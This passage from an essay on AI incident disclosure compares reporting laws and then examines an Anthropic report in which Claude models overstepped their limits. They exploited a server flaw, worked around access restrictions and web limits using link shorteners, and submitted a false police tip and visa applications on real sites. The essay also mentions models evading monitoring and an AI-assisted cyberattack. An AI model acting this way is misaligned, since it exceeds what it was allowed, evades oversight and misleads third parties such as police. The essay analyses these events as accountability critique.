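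More disclosure may not fix this. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that companies that warned of cybersecurity breaches in their filings were more likely to suffer one later. That link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include the warning regardless of their own risk. AI warnings may be following the same pattern. The share of large US companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, and a warning this common doesn't help investors tell careful companies from careless ones.

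### Whom AI companies have to tell

Newer laws deal with AI incidents directly. The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the largest and most advanced ones.

| Law | In force | Who receives the report | Deadline | What it must contain |
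|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Originally due on 2 August 2026 (see below) | National authorities | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Details of the incident; the first report may be incomplete |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | Under the code: dates, harm, chain of events, the model's role, the company's response and, in time, the root cause |
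| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Much the same as in California |

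In 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed delaying the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for most of them and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the 2026 amendments brought it much closer to California's law.

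The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it comes closest to the way aviation investigators work. A company that signs it has two days to send a first report if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model itself. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It has to report once it reasonably suspects that its model was involved, even if it isn't certain.

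All of these reports go to authorities. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the EU doesn't require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the public. California exempts the reports from its public records law, though its emergency office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

Like a confidential reviewer, an authority can see details that would be unsafe to publish. It can also compare a company's private reports with its public statements. If a company tells California officials that a model evaded its monitoring for a month but tells the public that its monitoring works well, the officials will notice the contradiction, even if nobody else can.

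SB 53 also regulates what companies say in public. It bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. As written, the ban covers exaggerated dangers as well as false reassurance. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety policies. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, so a company has a defence if it honestly missed a gap in its safeguards, but not if it knew about the gap.

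SB 53 doesn't cover most of what companies publish about misuse. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It probably wouldn't cover a company's statement that exaggerated AI's share of the work in an ordinary data theft.

The White House has made a broader demand with less legal backing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported in September that six AI companies had agreed to a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 9 October the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to disclose incidents "immediately" and said this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that the task force hadn't explained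 how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be. It also hadn't defined an incident, so its demand, read literally, could cover every wrong answer from a chatbot.

In November the task force urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Aviation has offered similar protection for decades. US pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Such protection works best when it covers the act of reporting but not the conduct itself, so that a company can't escape the consequences of recklessness by reporting it.

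### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The task force was reacting to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, which described four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access.

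In one case, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police department later found the tip in its records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

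The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". That delay includes both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it then took to report it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date Anthropic found the tip in its logs, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date Anthropic told the police.

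| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The incident went unnoticed for 72 days, almost 90% of the time before the police heard about it. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened those 72 days, and it could discourage companies from looking. Better monitoring would have helped more. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

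The nine-day delay after 29 September is harder to excuse than the longer delay before it. The police needed only a short message: "On 18 July one of our AI models sent you a false tip about this case. Please disregard it." Anthropic could have sent that on 29 September and explained the rest later, though it may have needed time to search for similar cases and work out why they happened. The delay would have mattered if a detective had been following up the tip.

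None of the AI laws would clearly have required even that message, because nobody died or was injured and a single false tip is far from a catastrophe. If the laws' deadlines had applied, nine days would have met California's 15-day limit but missed New York's 72-hour limit.

Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified "to date" had "minimal real-world impact". "To date" suits an early statement because it leaves room for more cases. "Minimal real-world impact" was accurate as far as anyone knows, but it describes only the outcome. The impact was small partly because a spam filter caught the tip, and a reader worried about the next false tip would want to know that. Anthropic could have covered both the outcome and the reason by writing, "The tip did no harm that we know of, because the police website marked it as spam."

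The company didn't name the organisations involved, explaining that names could expose weaknesses in their systems and that the organisations had asked not to be named. Giving reasons is much better than leaving the names out without explanation, but the names soon became public. The Philadelphia police identified themselves, and a State Department official told Curi and colleagues that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department hadn't processed any of them, and nobody had hacked its systems.

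Government officials and journalists used stronger words than Anthropic. The task force spoke of "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. The applications were certainly false, but "fraudulent" suggests that someone meant to gain by them. Axios called the incidents "breaches" in its headline, which most readers would take to mean hacking. Novaknown's headline implies that Claude broke an instruction not to submit anything destructive. This is less clear from Anthropic's account, in which the company had also banned logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The people who wrote the instructions could fairly be asked whether a false murder tip counts as "destructive".

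The task force also told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". A company can't always give the public full transparency and keep a victim's name private at the victim's request. A better rule would be to tell the victim everything immediately and tell the public as much as the victim's safety allows.

### The attack on the European Commission

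Public bodies face the same choices when they are the victims. On 19 November 2026, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that someone had used AI tools to attack the Commission in October. ABC News' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026) reported that this was the first such attack the EU had announced.

The Commission had detected the attack on 22 October, 28 days earlier, and commented publicly only after the news site Politico had reported it. EU institutions must warn CERT-EU, the EU's own cybersecurity service, within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send it a fuller notification within 72 hours. No similar deadline applied to telling the public, so the Commission could have met those deadlines and still said nothing publicly for a month.

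Regnier confirmed the date, the use of AI, an investigation, and that the Commission had taken several applications offline and restored most of them. He did not name a culprit, and he declined to confirm Politico's report that the attack had lasted at least ten days and affected tools for translation, expenses, salaries and timesheets. This is a reasonable amount to disclose during an unfinished investigation, and it resembles an aviation preliminary report.

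The claim about AI is the weak part. Regnier said that people can misuse AI tools to find vulnerabilities, and then that "this was done with AI tools". He may have meant that the attackers used AI to find a way in, or that AI carried out the whole attack. Victims usually see only what reaches their systems, where an ordinary script can look much like an AI agent. The Commission might have recovered the attackers' tools or had help from an AI company, but Regnier didn't say what evidence it had, so readers couldn't tell whether the claim was a finding or a guess.

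Regnier's reassurance was narrower than it sounded. He said there was no evidence of a data breach "affecting commission staff as a whole", which would be true even if the attackers had taken the records of 500 people. The summary in *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (Arghire, 2026) omitted that qualifier and reported no evidence of a data breach. The Commission could have prevented this by addressing full and partial breaches separately, for example: "We have found no sign that anyone took data on all our staff. We are still checking whether they took data on some."

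### What a dated correction should contain

Any early statement may need correcting, and a company can plan for that when it writes one. If it numbers the main claims, it can easily withdraw one later. It can also give the date of the next update so that readers know when to look again, and it should publish something on that date even if it has learned nothing new.

A company can publish a false statement without having made a mistake. If it publishes ten claims that it considers 70% likely, about three should turn out to be false, and if its 70% claims always come true, it is being too cautious. A correction should say whether the company misread evidence it already had or received new evidence, because readers have reason to trust its next report less mainly if it misread the evidence.

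Anthropic's note on the corrected request rate in its 2025 espionage report had a date and explained what had changed. A fuller correction would contain:

- the dates of the original statement and the correction
- the old wording next to the new wording
- the reason for the change, and whether it was an error or new evidence
- the conclusions that change as a result, and those that don't
- what the company still doesn't know, and when it expects to say more.

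For Anthropic's July explanation of the security-test incidents, it might have read:

"This correction of 9 September 2026 updates our 30 July report, which described three incidents as closer to a failure of our testing setup than of our models' alignment. We have since found a fourth incident, which our first search missed. In a new test, a model also kept attacking after we made it clearer that it wasn't in a simulation. We now think the models' own behaviour was part of the cause. Our account of how they reached the internet hasn't changed."

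The company should put the correction at the top of the original page, because people will keep arriving through old links, and leave the old text readable below it. It should also send the correction to the journalists who quoted the original and to any partners who received the evidence. If the company wrongly accused someone, it should tell that person first and clear them in the correction's headline as plainly as it accused them.
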